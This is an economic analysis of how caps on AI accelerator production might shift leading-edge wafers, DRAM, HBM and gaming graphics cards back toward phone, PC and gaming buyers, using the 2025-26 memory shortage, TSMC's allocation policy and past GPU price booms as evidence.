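How much the packaging shortage protects phone makers' wafer supply is uncertain. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the CoWoS shortage was easing and that wafers had become the main limit. In July, however, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He said TSMC would welcome packaging by competitors such as Intel because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. That would hurt phone makers, because each new packaging line outside TSMC lets AI companies use more of the wafers that phones also need.

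PC processors compete more directly with AI accelerators for substrates than phone processors do, because PC processors and accelerators both generally use substrates insulated with a film called ABF, while phone processors mostly use another type. A large accelerator needs several times the substrate area of a PC processor. There is little public evidence that PC makers have lost substrates to AI, though an analyst on the October call named ABF, along with HBM and packaging, as a possible limit on AI's growth.

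AI data centres also compete with phones and PCs for some of the cheap chips that support the processor, such as power-management chips, which manufacturers make on mature nodes. TSMC reported in July that power-management chips were in short supply because AI data centres use so many of them, although demand for most other mature chips was weak. A cap on leading-edge wafers would not cover power-management chips.

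### How TSMC divides its wafers

TSMC agrees capacity with customers ahead of time rather than auctioning wafers to the highest bidder. Customers usually start discussing capacity on an advanced node two to three years ahead, according to the Institute for Progress, and some pay in advance to secure it. They decide later exactly which chips to make with it, which is how Nvidia could switch so quickly from the H200 to Rubin and back.

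TSMC makes its own forecast before it invests in new factories. It compares customers' requests with its view of the whole market and talks to the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips. Wei said in July that TSMC checks the progress of AI data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. By October it was sending teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States.

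Wafer prices have risen much less than the shortage might suggest. TechNode reported that TSMC planned to raise 3-nanometre wafer prices by up to 15 per cent in the second half of 2026. In July Wei rejected sudden four- or fivefold increases, saying customers could not survive them. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 per cent, compared with the 86 per cent he cited for a memory company. If TSMC kept to this policy under a wafer cap, prices would not rise enough to balance supply and demand. Who got wafers would then depend more on TSMC's choice of customers than on the bidding described earlier.

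The sources disagree about how TSMC divides its capacity among customers. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said, "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites". Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and say that AI customers come first because their chips are larger, sell for more and account for most of TSMC's growth. These accounts can both be true if TSMC plans capacity around the growth it expects from each customer, since a fast-growing AI company would then get more wafers than a phone company with flat sales.

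Even AI companies can't always get all the capacity they want. In late 2025, TSMC reportedly could not give Google all the packaging it had asked for. Apple still has a strong position. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's spending at TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, although its share of TSMC's revenue fell from a peak of 25 per cent to 20 per cent. In September 2026, Chen still described Apple, alongside Nvidia, as dominating TSMC's advanced capacity. Smaller customers are most at risk, because few of the 534 companies TSMC made chips for in 2025 can order enough chips to fill a factory.

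### What phone and PC chip designers have done

Chip designers can bear most of the increase in wafer prices. If a 3-nanometre wafer costs $20,000 and yields 500 working phone processors, a 15 per cent increase adds $6 to each processor. A phone maker that can't get enough processors loses the sale of the whole phone, so most designers have worked harder to secure supply than to avoid the increase.

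Phone-chip designers began moving flagship processors to the newer 2-nanometre node in 2026. Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*, reports that their main aim was to avoid the heavily booked 3-nanometre lines.

The newer 2-nanometre node is also crowded. AMD is using it for part of its MI400 accelerator, and other AI designers are expected to follow. TSMC plans to more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Even so, Liu (2026) expects in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* that designers may have to divide their products between nodes until the end of that year, with 2-nanometre processors in flagships and older technology in other phones. Chiam and colleagues expect some companies without enough 3-nanometre wafers to keep selling existing models for longer. This kind of shortage leads to smaller improvements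 from one year's phone to the next, which are harder to measure than phones being out of stock.

Companies that design phone and PC processors could also turn to Samsung or Intel to make them. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) reported in early 2026 that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were fully booked through 2027 and that some major customers were considering a move. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel's Panther Lake PC processor and Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor reached the market in the first quarter of 2026 with 2-nanometre-class technology, ahead of any such chip from TSMC. These chips show that the two companies' factories work, and Panther Lake may have reduced Intel's need for TSMC wafers. But Intel and Samsung designed the chips for their own factories, so their release doesn't show that Qualcomm or MediaTek could switch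 quickly.

Wei argues that chip companies couldn't switch foundries quickly. He told analysts in July that the process takes about five years, from learning the technology and making test chips to full production. He has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving, and five years seems long for a company that already works with two foundries. Still, a chip designed for TSMC's 3-nanometre node would have to be redesigned before Samsung could make it, because each foundry has its own design rules. If a wafer cap applied worldwide, companies that moved would also have to compete for the new foundry's limited supply.

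### How soon could a freed line make phone chips?

The switch to phone processors would be quickest on a 3-nanometre line that has been making Rubin chips. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek already have finished designs for that node, and TSMC has the masks, the patterned plates used to print their circuits. TSMC could start extra phone wafers as soon as the line had room for them. The first additional processors would probably be ready four to six months later, after several months in the factory and a few weeks of packaging and testing. Wei's five years would not apply, because the designs and the factory already exist.

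Wafers already in production would somewhat delay a switch to phone processors. TSMC can't turn a half-finished Rubin wafer into a phone wafer, and at any time it has several months' worth of AI wafers in progress. If a cap took effect without warning, regulators would have to either let TSMC finish those wafers and count them against the quota, or make it scrap them. Neither option would make the first phone processors arrive sooner.

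A line that had been making Blackwells on the 5-nanometre node could switch to PC processors such as AMD's Ryzen 9000, or to cheaper phone chips designed for that node. To make chips for newer phones, TSMC would have to convert the line to 3 nanometres, and it has not said how long that takes. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC also sends some layers of 3-nanometre chips to other factories for processing. A designer moving a cheaper chip up from an older node would also need a new design, which typically takes a year or more.

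Demand for phone processors was already weakening in 2026. In March, phone makers were still placing orders on the assumption that sales would grow slightly, but Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would fall by more than 10 per cent as more expensive memory raised phone prices. They expected AI companies to take over the wafers that phone makers gave up. In October, Wei still described consumer markets as weak.

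The timing of a cap would also affect which phones benefited. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it made an exception for 3 nanometres because of AI. It plans to start 3-nanometre production at new factories in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, in Arizona in 2027, and in Japan in 2028. By then, many flagship phones will probably use 2-nanometre processors. A cap that began in 2028 would free a large amount of 3-nanometre capacity when the most expensive phones no longer needed it, so buyers of mid-range phones and laptops would gain the most.

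## What does the memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 show?

Memory is the one part of the chip industry where AI has already taken a large amount of supply from ordinary computing, and this happened without a cap. In late 2025, phone and PC makers began to run short of DRAM and NAND flash, which stores files when the power is off. A year later, few in the industry expected the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028.

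The shortage resembles a mild capacity freeze during a boom in AI demand. Total output did not fall. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, forecast that DRAM supply would grow by 16 per cent in 2026, which is slow by the industry's standards. Phone and PC makers still ended up with less, so data centres must have taken more than the entire increase.

### Why HBM uses so much silicon

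HBM and ordinary DRAM use the same kind of memory cell and are made on the same production lines (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). But HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, a ratio that *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) also attributes to a Micron executive.

A wafer of HBM holds fewer bits than a wafer of DDR5, the current type of DRAM in PCs and servers, partly because parts that don't store data take up more of each HBM die. An HBM stack of the HBM3E generation has 1,024 data connections, while a single DDR5 chip has 16 or fewer. Each HBM die needs extra circuits to drive its connections and extra room for the stack's vertical wires.

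The rest of the difference comes from stacking, because one bad die can ruin all the good ones bonded to it. If each layer succeeds 97 per cent of the time, a stack of eight layers works 78 per cent of the time and a stack of twelve works 69 per cent of the time. If the dies also need twice the area for the same number of bits, the twelve-layer stack uses 2 ÷ 0.69, or about 2.9 times as much wafer. These numbers are illustrative, since manufacturers keep their yields secret.

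Memory makers accepted this penalty because AI customers paid more than enough for HBM to make up for it and signed contracts lasting several years. When ordinary DRAM sold for 20 to 30 cents a gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte), HBM had to sell for only 60 to 90 cents to bring in as much money per wafer, not counting the cost of stacking.

By late 2026 the incentive had probably reversed. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* gives estimates from the research firm Counterpoint of about $2 a gigabit for DRAM and nearly $4 for HBM4, the newest generation. If a wafer yields three times as many gigabits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, it would earn $6 as DRAM for every $4 it earns as HBM. The true gap may be smaller, because the $2 figure seems to be an average that includes some HBM. Even so, a manufacturer with no existing commitments would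 have reason to move wafers back. None has done so on a large scale, most likely because of existing contracts. According to Rojas, Micron had committed all its HBM for 2026 at fixed prices.

### How far prices rose

News reports most often quote the price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, an older type still common in PCs. That price rose from $26 in September 2026 to $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly rise in a row. A newer chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, cost $48 in September 2026, up from $8.70 eleven months earlier, as Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*.

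DDR4, the older chip, costs $3.44 per gigabit, and the newer one costs $3.00. DDR4 is more expensive because the three big manufacturers are moving their factories to newer products, so its price somewhat exaggerates the shortage. Counterpoint's average across all DRAM was $1.90 per gigabit, which includes purchases under older, cheaper contracts. Smaller Taiwanese firms have filled some of the gap in DDR4 supply. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports, from TrendForce data, that Nanya's DRAM revenue rose by 60 per cent in a single quarter.

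Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 per cent more than a year earlier. Compared with the previous quarter, revenue grew 24.5 per cent, according to TrendForce, and shipments grew about 4 per cent, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), a Chinese news item. Together these figures imply that the average price rose by about a fifth in three months. Many reports set the 4 per cent rise in shipments beside the 369 per cent rise in revenue, but the two figures cover different periods.

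Price increases have begun to slow. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026, partly because long-term contracts with a maximum price now cover about half of all purchases. Phone and PC makers are also close to the limit of what they can pay.

On 3 December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory and drives to consumers under its Crucial brand, with the last shipments in February 2026. It still supplies PC and phone manufacturers, so the decision hurt people who build or upgrade their own computers most.

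### Phones, PCs and consoles

IDC's forecasts for 2026 show how badly the industry underestimated the shortage. In December 2025, IDC left its official forecasts unchanged but published two pessimistic scenarios. Ten weeks later, its *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) was already more pessimistic than both scenarios. The May and August figures come from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). The latest figures come from *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), which reports IDC's forecast of 2 December.

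| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | PC shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (two scenarios) | −2.9% or −5.2% | −4.9% or −8.9% | +3% to +8% |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | −11.3% | +14% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | – | about +21% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | – | +27.6% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −13.9% | +28.7% |

Phone shipments fell by 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly fall on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In August, IDC had expected a fall of 27 per cent for the second half of the year. The small improvement for phones in December is less encouraging than it looks, because some manufacturers had raised production in the expectation that parts would be even scarcer in 2027. Some of the extra phones made in 2026 may therefore be ones that they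 would otherwise have built in 2027.

IDC now forecasts 953 million phones in 2027, a further fall of 12.6 per cent, and 227 million PCs, a fall of 11.2 per cent. In February it had expected phone sales to grow in 2027. Counterpoint's forecast for 2026 is almost the same as IDC's, but Counterpoint expects a drop of only 6 per cent in 2027, according to Prokerala's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

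The expected fall in phone shipments is all in phones under $200. Manufacturers shipped 533 million of these in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). That drop of about 353 million is larger than the 314 million drop for the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise slightly, although some of those will be models that used to cost less than $200.

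The disappearance of cheap phones also raises the average price, even when individual prices stay the same. If phones under $200 cost $120 on average and all others $700 in both 2025 and 2027, the change in the mix alone would raise the average from about $456 to $590. IDC's forecast for 2027 is $682, so a good part of the increase could come from cheap phones leaving the market. People who could only afford a cheap phone would be little better off than if prices had risen.

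The cost of parts explains why the shortage has affected cheap phones most. At the end of 2025, IDC put memory at 15 to 20 per cent of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone and 10 to 15 per cent in an expensive one. Memory costs have since risen by about 350 per cent, which alone would make the mid-range phone's parts 52 to 70 per cent more expensive. Makers of cheap phones have very thin margins, so they must raise prices, fit less memory or drop the model. In IDC's example, a phone that would once have had 12 gigabytes of memory and 256 of storage now has 8 and 128 at the same price. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60 per cent.

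This affects poorer countries most. In February Popal and Jeronimo (2026) forecast a fall of 20.6 per cent in the Middle East and Africa, the steepest of any region, and concluded that phones under $100 had become permanently uneconomic. IDC expected some people to go back to phones without apps.

Apple has done much better, as large companies with long contracts tend to. Popal and colleagues expected iPhone shipments to fall by 1.3 per cent in 2026 and Android shipments by 24.3 per cent. But even Apple raised the starting price of its iPhone 18 Pro models by $100. Making memory does not protect a phone business either. Samsung's mobile and network division lost money in the same quarter that the company earned a record profit.

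Cheap laptops are in much the same position as cheap phones. IDC saw no way to make a $400 laptop profitable while memory prices were doubling, and in December 2026 it told shoppers that the holiday sales might be their last chance to buy a mainstream laptop at a budget price. Laptop makers can fit less memory, but console makers can't, because every game for a console is written for a fixed amount. They can only raise the price or accept a smaller margin.

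### How much of the shortage did AI cause?

Memory prices have always moved in cycles, and this rise began before the AI shortage did. The price of the DDR4 chip rose every month for 19 months up to October 2026, so the rise began in April 2025, about half a year before the shortage started by IDC's dating. The price of a benchmark flash chip had risen for 21 months in a row when it levelled off in October, so that rise began in January 2025. Both chips are older products that manufacturers were already phasing out. The market was also recovering from the slump of 2022 and 2023. Companies that had just been paying for idle production lines had little reason to start new factories, which take years to build.

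The last big memory boom, in 2018, gives a rough idea of how far an ordinary cycle can raise prices. Server memory then peaked at about $1 a gigabit, roughly half of today's average. Manufacturers now fit more bits on a wafer, so a similar boom today would probably peak lower. This suggests that the ordinary cycle explains less than half of today's price.

Flash memory also became much more expensive, although HBM contains no flash, which complicates the usual explanation that HBM crowds out everything else. Flash revenue in the third quarter was about 400 per cent higher than a year earlier on only 14 per cent more bits, according to Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*. The average price per bit had therefore more than quadrupled, rising about as much as phone makers' memory costs. AI is a large part of the reason, since data centres buy huge numbers of flash drives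 and memory makers have devoted cleanroom space and money to products for AI. But a cap that dealt only with HBM would do little to ease the shortage of flash, which every phone and laptop also needs.

Fear of the shortage has probably made it worse. Choi, an analyst at Counterpoint, says customers now compete to secure supply instead of haggling over the price. As with TSMC's wafers, some customers may be ordering more than they need.

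AI nevertheless looks like the largest cause. Based on the Internet Governance Project's estimates, the growth of HBM since 2023 has alone removed 18 per cent of the wafers available for everything else. That reduction is nearly as large as the manufacturers' own cuts in 2023, but this time demand was rising. The figure also excludes the ordinary DRAM that AI servers use.

Besides memory, IDC mentions US tariffs and the rising cost of other parts as reasons for lost phone sales. PC makers rushed out machines around the end of 2025 to beat the price rises, and people who bought one will not need another for years. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that analysts expect no rebound in PC sales even if the AI boom slows. A cap could therefore make memory much cheaper without bringing sales back to their 2025 level.

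### What each cap would do to memory

Cutting the number of accelerators frees both the HBM they carry and the ordinary DRAM in their servers. Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which takes as much wafer as 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each general-purpose processor has 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on Counterpoint's research. Two Rubins share each processor, which adds 750 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM per Rubin.

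Each Rubin therefore uses as much DRAM manufacturing capacity as about 1,600 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 200 phones with 8 gigabytes each. A cap that cut output by a million Rubins would free enough DRAM capacity for 200 million phones, but enough leading-edge wafers for only about 80 million phone processors.

A cap on HBM alone would work less well, because nearly half of the memory used with a Rubin chip is ordinary DRAM, and AI companies want more of it. Counterpoint finds that cloud companies used to install one general-purpose processor for every four AI chips and now install one for every two, because AI agents do much of their work on ordinary processors. In the third quarter, HBM revenue nearly doubled, while revenue from server and PC DRAM grew by 500 per cent and revenue from low-power DRAM by almost 400 per cent. Most of that difference is due to price, so it is weak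 evidence of where the wafers went. It does mean that an AI company without HBM would bid against phone and PC makers for DRAM.

Suppose memory makers process 100 DRAM wafers, of which 20 become HBM, 30 become ordinary memory for AI data centres and 50 go to everyone else. The HBM figure is the Internet Governance Project's estimate. The figure for ordinary AI memory is an assumption, roughly consistent with IDC's finding that supply agreements and committed AI orders take up about half of all DRAM and flash capacity.

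| Case | HBM | Other memory for AI | Everyone else | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 | 30 | 50 | – |
| Product cap halves accelerators | 10 | 15 to 30 | 60 to 75 | +20% to +50% |
| HBM cap halves HBM | 10 | 30 to 40 | 50 to 60 | 0 to +20% |
| Total cut by 20, AI keeps its share | 20 | 30 | 30 | −40% |

Under the product cap, everyone else gets 75 wafers if AI companies also buy fewer servers, and 60 if they keep buying the same amount of ordinary memory for servers without accelerators.

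Under the HBM cap, other buyers gain nothing if AI companies take all ten freed wafers as ordinary DRAM. AI companies would then have to install three times as many gigabytes as they gave up. This is possible because designers can make up for slower memory by running many more chips in parallel, but it is near the limit of what seems likely.

A cut in total DRAM wafers would repeat the shortage on a larger scale. A 20 per cent cut would become a 40 per cent cut for everyone outside AI, because AI companies hold the contracts and can pay more. Rising prices would partly limit the loss, as with processor wafers, but phone and PC buyers are already paying very high prices.

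### How soon would consumers benefit?

If manufacturers switched from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, the first chips would probably be ready in four to five months. This is an estimate from the steps involved, since no manufacturer has made the switch on a large scale. Manufacturers would not need to move their wafer-processing machines, and they already have finished designs for DDR5 and low-power DRAM. A DRAM wafer spends about three months in the factory, and testing and packaging take several more weeks. Phone makers couldn't use the HBM dies already on the line, because the dies' layout only suits stacking.

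Wholesale memory prices could fall quickly, perhaps on the day a government announced the cap, if buyers stopped hoarding memory. Shoppers would wait longer for lower prices, perhaps nine months to a year, while phone and laptop makers used up memory they had bought at the old price.

Long-term contracts are the main obstacle to a quick recovery. SK hynix has committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under such contracts, according to Herbst, and Counterpoint expects them to support prices. Depending on the contract, a cap might release a customer from an order for HBM that it could no longer use. But it would give no one a reason to cancel an order for ordinary server memory, which cloud companies could use in other servers or resell. Server modules don't fit most PCs, and no phone can use them. Any requirement to release booked capacity would therefore have to cover memory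 as well as processor wafers.

Supply contracts are less reliable for the small companies that need them most. Gerry Chen, head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, told investors in November 2026 that suppliers were not delivering the full amounts in the company's contracts. Team Group had to buy the rest on the open market for 30 to 50 per cent more. If a cap on total wafers made memory even scarcer, small companies could expect more of these shortfalls under their contracts.

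How much a product cap would help also depends on when it began. IDC expects supply to ease in the second half of 2028, and 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) reports that IDC forecasts 3.1 per cent growth in phone shipments in 2028. A cap in early 2027 could bring cheaper memory to the shops around the end of that year, some months before IDC expects supply to ease. If the shortage lasts until 2030, as SK hynix expects, the gain would be larger. But Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, warns that memory booms have always ended once new factories came into production. If a cap began then, memory makers would already have too much capacity and would probably shut down lines, as they did in 2023.

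## Would AI buyers turn to gaming graphics cards?

Some would, and they would compete with people who buy the most expensive gaming cards. Under a product cap, companies would still want to do as much AI work as before. Those that couldn't get an accelerator would look for the best chip outside the cap, which would often be a gaming card if gaming cards were exempt. Card prices could therefore rise even as the cap freed wafers and memory to make more cards.

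### How gaming cards compare with accelerators

Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. TSMC makes the processors for this card and for the H200 and B200 accelerators on versions of its 5-nanometre node.

| | RTX 5090 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 210 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 141 GB | 192 GB |
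| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |

The arithmetic figures assume that the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results in 32 bits, as is usual in training. The RTX 5090 runs twice as fast, at about 420 trillion operations a second, if it also adds in 16 bits. That is less accurate but often good enough for running a finished model.

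The RTX 5090 is good at running models that fit in its memory. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read the language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes if each is stored in 4 bits. The RTX 5090 can read 15 gigabytes about 120 times a second and the H200 about 320 times, so for a single user the RTX 5090 runs the model at more than a third of the H200's speed. It also works well for generating images and for adapting small models to new tasks. The H200's advantage grows when it serves many users at once, because it has room in memory for all their conversations.

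Training large models is much harder on gaming cards. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so one RTX 5090 can hold a model of only 2 billion parameters. Holding a trillion-parameter model would take 500 of these cards, compared with about 115 H200s. The cards would have to exchange data constantly over links a seventh as fast as the H200's. They would also use about four times as much electricity as H200s for the same arithmetic.

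### Are gaming cards still a bargain?

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examined gaming cards as a way for Chinese companies to get around export controls. It found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. IAPS identified practical obstacles, such as cards that don't fit neatly into servers and a driver licence that forbids data-centre use, but thought a substantial engineering effort could overcome them.

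At its list price, the RTX 5090 is still cheaper than an H200 for the same computing speed. It costs about $9.50 per trillion operations a second, or $4.80 in its faster mode. An H200 costs about $30 if it sells for $30,000, the lower end of the US online prices that the Institute for Progress found in March 2026. But hardly anyone can buy an RTX 5090 at list price. Sellers on Amazon were asking $8,500 in October, or about $40 per trillion operations a second and $20 in the faster mode, so the card had lost most of its price advantage.

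IAPS underestimated how far gaming cards would fall behind data-centre chips in speed. It estimated that data-centre chips would be about three times faster than gaming cards at training large models in 2025 and about five times faster by 2035. The B200 data-centre chip's rated speed is already more than ten times that of the RTX 5090 gaming card, or over five times if the RTX 5090 uses its faster mode.

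Some buyers would still find an $8,500 card worthwhile because they would otherwise rent. The Institute for Progress put the typical price of renting an H200 at about $4 an hour at the end of 2025, up from $3.20 a year earlier. At $4 an hour, $8,500 would rent an H200 for 2,125 hours, or about three months of continuous use. For a small company or university group that would rarely use an H200's full speed, buying the card can save money within a year. A product cap would raise rental prices and make buying a card more attractive.

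### The cryptocurrency precedent

Buyers who were not gamers have already caused two booms in gaming card prices. Both times, many of them were mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people for doing large numbers of repetitive calculations. Graphics cards were the best widely available hardware for those calculations.

In early 2018, Nvidia's GTX 1070, with a list price of $379, sold for around $700, and many other cards cost close to twice their list prices. Ethereum's price then collapsed, and cards were back near list price by the autumn. Shops and card makers had too many cards left, and Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 45 per cent lower than a year earlier.

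The second boom was bigger. In May 2021, Nvidia's cards sold for about three times their list prices in German shops, and an RTX 3080 with a list price of $699 resold for around $2,000. Prices fell through the first half of 2022 as mining became less profitable, and many cards were near list price by the summer. In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining, and miners sold large numbers of used cards.

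Miners were only partly to blame for the second boom, because people stuck at home during the pandemic were also buying gaming PCs and factories were short of parts. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners bought about 700,000 cards in the first quarter of 2021, out of nearly 12 million shipped. Even if that estimate is too low, it suggests that a fairly small group of extra buyers can raise prices a lot when factories can't increase output.

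AI buyers would probably want fewer kinds of graphics card than cryptocurrency miners did. Mining needed little memory and almost no communication between cards, so miners could use nearly any mid-range card. AI buyers mostly want large memories and Nvidia's software, and have little use for a cheap card with 8 gigabytes of memory. But a cap might last for many years, so gamers couldn't count on AI demand disappearing as suddenly as mining demand did.

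### What happened in China?

Since 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the best accelerators, Chinese buyers have been in a position similar to the one buyers would face under a product cap. When the United States extended the restrictions to the RTX 4090 gaming card in October 2023, some Chinese sellers raised their prices to as much as 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), compared with 12,999 yuan at the card's launch there. Gamers were also rushing to buy before supplies ran out, so demand from AI companies explains only part of the increase.

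Nobody has published a reliable count of the gaming cards doing AI work in China. IAPS judged that Chinese companies were probably using them for small and medium-sized jobs, and cited reports that resellers were stockpiling cards and workshops were adding memory to them. It estimated that a determined buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. But these cards would probably supply at most a fifth as much computing power as the AI chips China was expected to make itself.

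Chinese companies prefer accelerators when they can get them. According to the Institute for Progress, they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026 at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. The H200 was already a generation behind Nvidia's best chip.

### Gaming cards in 2026

Gaming cards are already in short supply without a cap. Windows Central reported rumours in December 2025 that Nvidia would cut production of gaming cards by up to 40 per cent in early 2026 because of the memory shortage. The Institute for Progress later put the expected cut at 30 to 40 per cent for certain models, with the memory going to AI chips instead. It also said Nvidia had reportedly cancelled all new gaming cards for 2026, which would be its first year without a new gaming card in nearly three decades. AMD released a new card, the RX 9070 GRE, but it was 17 per cent slower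 than the existing RX 9070 and had the same list price.

The reported cut had little effect on prices at first. The hardware site TechSpot (2026) compared the lowest prices in ten countries and found that in July cards cost an average of 16 per cent more than their list prices, or 10 per cent without the RTX 5090. The price of PC memory, by contrast, had more than quadrupled over the previous eight months. Slow sales helped keep card prices down, because shops still had stock they had bought before costs rose. Either Nvidia cut production less than reported, or gamers were buying fewer cards too.

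Prices rose much faster from August. PC Partner, one of the largest makers of graphics cards, warned that graphics processors would be in short supply as well as memory (James, 2026, *The rest of this year is going to suck even harder*). By the start of November, cards cost 35 per cent more than they had three months earlier, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

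The table compares US prices for the RTX 5090 and the RTX 5050, one of Nvidia's cheapest current cards. Most are TechSpot's figures for the cheapest card in stock. The September price of the RTX 5090 comes from TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). Its October price is the Amazon price in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*, so the last jump may be somewhat exaggerated.

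| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5050 |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $1,999 | $250 |
| November 2025 | $2,500 | $250 |
| April 2026 | $3,700 | $290 |
| July 2026 | $3,980 | $290 |
| September 2026 | about $5,000 | $310 |
| October 2026 | about $8,500 | $420 |

More expensive memory could explain nearly all of the rise in the RTX 5050's price but only about a tenth of the rise in the RTX 5090's. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the market price of DDR5 memory rose by about $2.45 a gigabit. If graphics memory rose by the same amount, the RTX 5050's 8 gigabytes would cost about $160 more, and its price rose by $170. The RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes would cost about $630 more, but its price rose by $6,000. These estimates are rough because card makers buy a different type of memory, often under contract.

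The rest of the RTX 5090's price increase probably comes from AI demand and a shortage of its processor, whose effects are hard to separate. TechSpot thought that at $4,000 the card made more sense for AI work than for games. Nvidia can also put the same processor into professional workstation cards for AI. In October, *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026) reported rumours that Nvidia was reserving the processors for those cards. Nine days later, *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) quoted a denial from Jeff Fisher, who runs Nvidia's gaming-card business. He said Nvidia was still making and shipping the RTX 5090, but admitted that supply was tight.

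Gamers have little reason to expect relief soon. *Nvidia might be about to cut GPU supply in a major way* (Allan, 2026) reported a rumour in late November that Nvidia would supply 20 to 30 per cent fewer gaming processors over the following few months. The RTX 5080 Super, a 24-gigabyte card, was rumoured for January 2027, but TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* describes a report that Nvidia has delayed it.

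### Would gamers gain or lose from a cap?

Under a product cap, most gamers would probably gain. Each B200 that Nvidia doesn't make frees enough silicon for about two RTX 5090 processors, or about nine of the smaller RTX 5060 processors. It also frees enough memory capacity for roughly eighteen RTX 5090s, so processors would be the tighter limit.

Matching the computing power of one B200 would take nearly eleven RTX 5090s. If AI buyers used these cards to replace about a fifth of the computing power they lost, they would use up all the silicon freed by the cap. If they could use the faster mode, they could replace nearly two fifths with the same silicon. Suppose a cap cut B200 output by a million and AI buyers replaced a tenth of the lost computing power. They would buy about 1.1 million RTX 5090s, leaving enough silicon for nearly four million RTX 5060s. If they replaced half, they would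 need 5.4 million RTX 5090s, and gamers would have fewer cards than before the cap.

A tenth seems more realistic than a half. The largest AI companies buy most accelerators, and they run models far too big for a gaming card. The buyers most likely to switch are small companies, universities and hobbyists, who would be priced out of accelerators first and whose models often fit on one card. China's experience also suggests a limited switch, although China has its own AI chips and the rest of the world would have no uncapped equivalent.

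People who want an RTX 5090 could still be worse off, because AI buyers would concentrate on that card and its successor. They would start buying at once, while TSMC would need several months to make extra processors. Today's cards use a 5-nanometre node, but much of the freed capacity would be at 3 nanometres, so some of the benefit would have to wait for converted production lines or a new generation of cards. The top cards could therefore become more expensive for six months or more, while the memory for cheaper cards fell in price.

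The outlook would be worse if Nvidia started designing gaming cards for AI buyers. IAPS points out that chip companies currently have an incentive to make gaming cards less useful for large AI jobs, so that businesses buy data-centre chips instead. It warns that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the companies' only way to sell to Chinese AI companies. A worldwide cap would have the same effect everywhere, since Nvidia couldn't sell more accelerators once it had used its quota. Exempt cards with more memory and faster links could also attract large AI companies, and buyers could then replace well over a fifth of the lost computing power with them.

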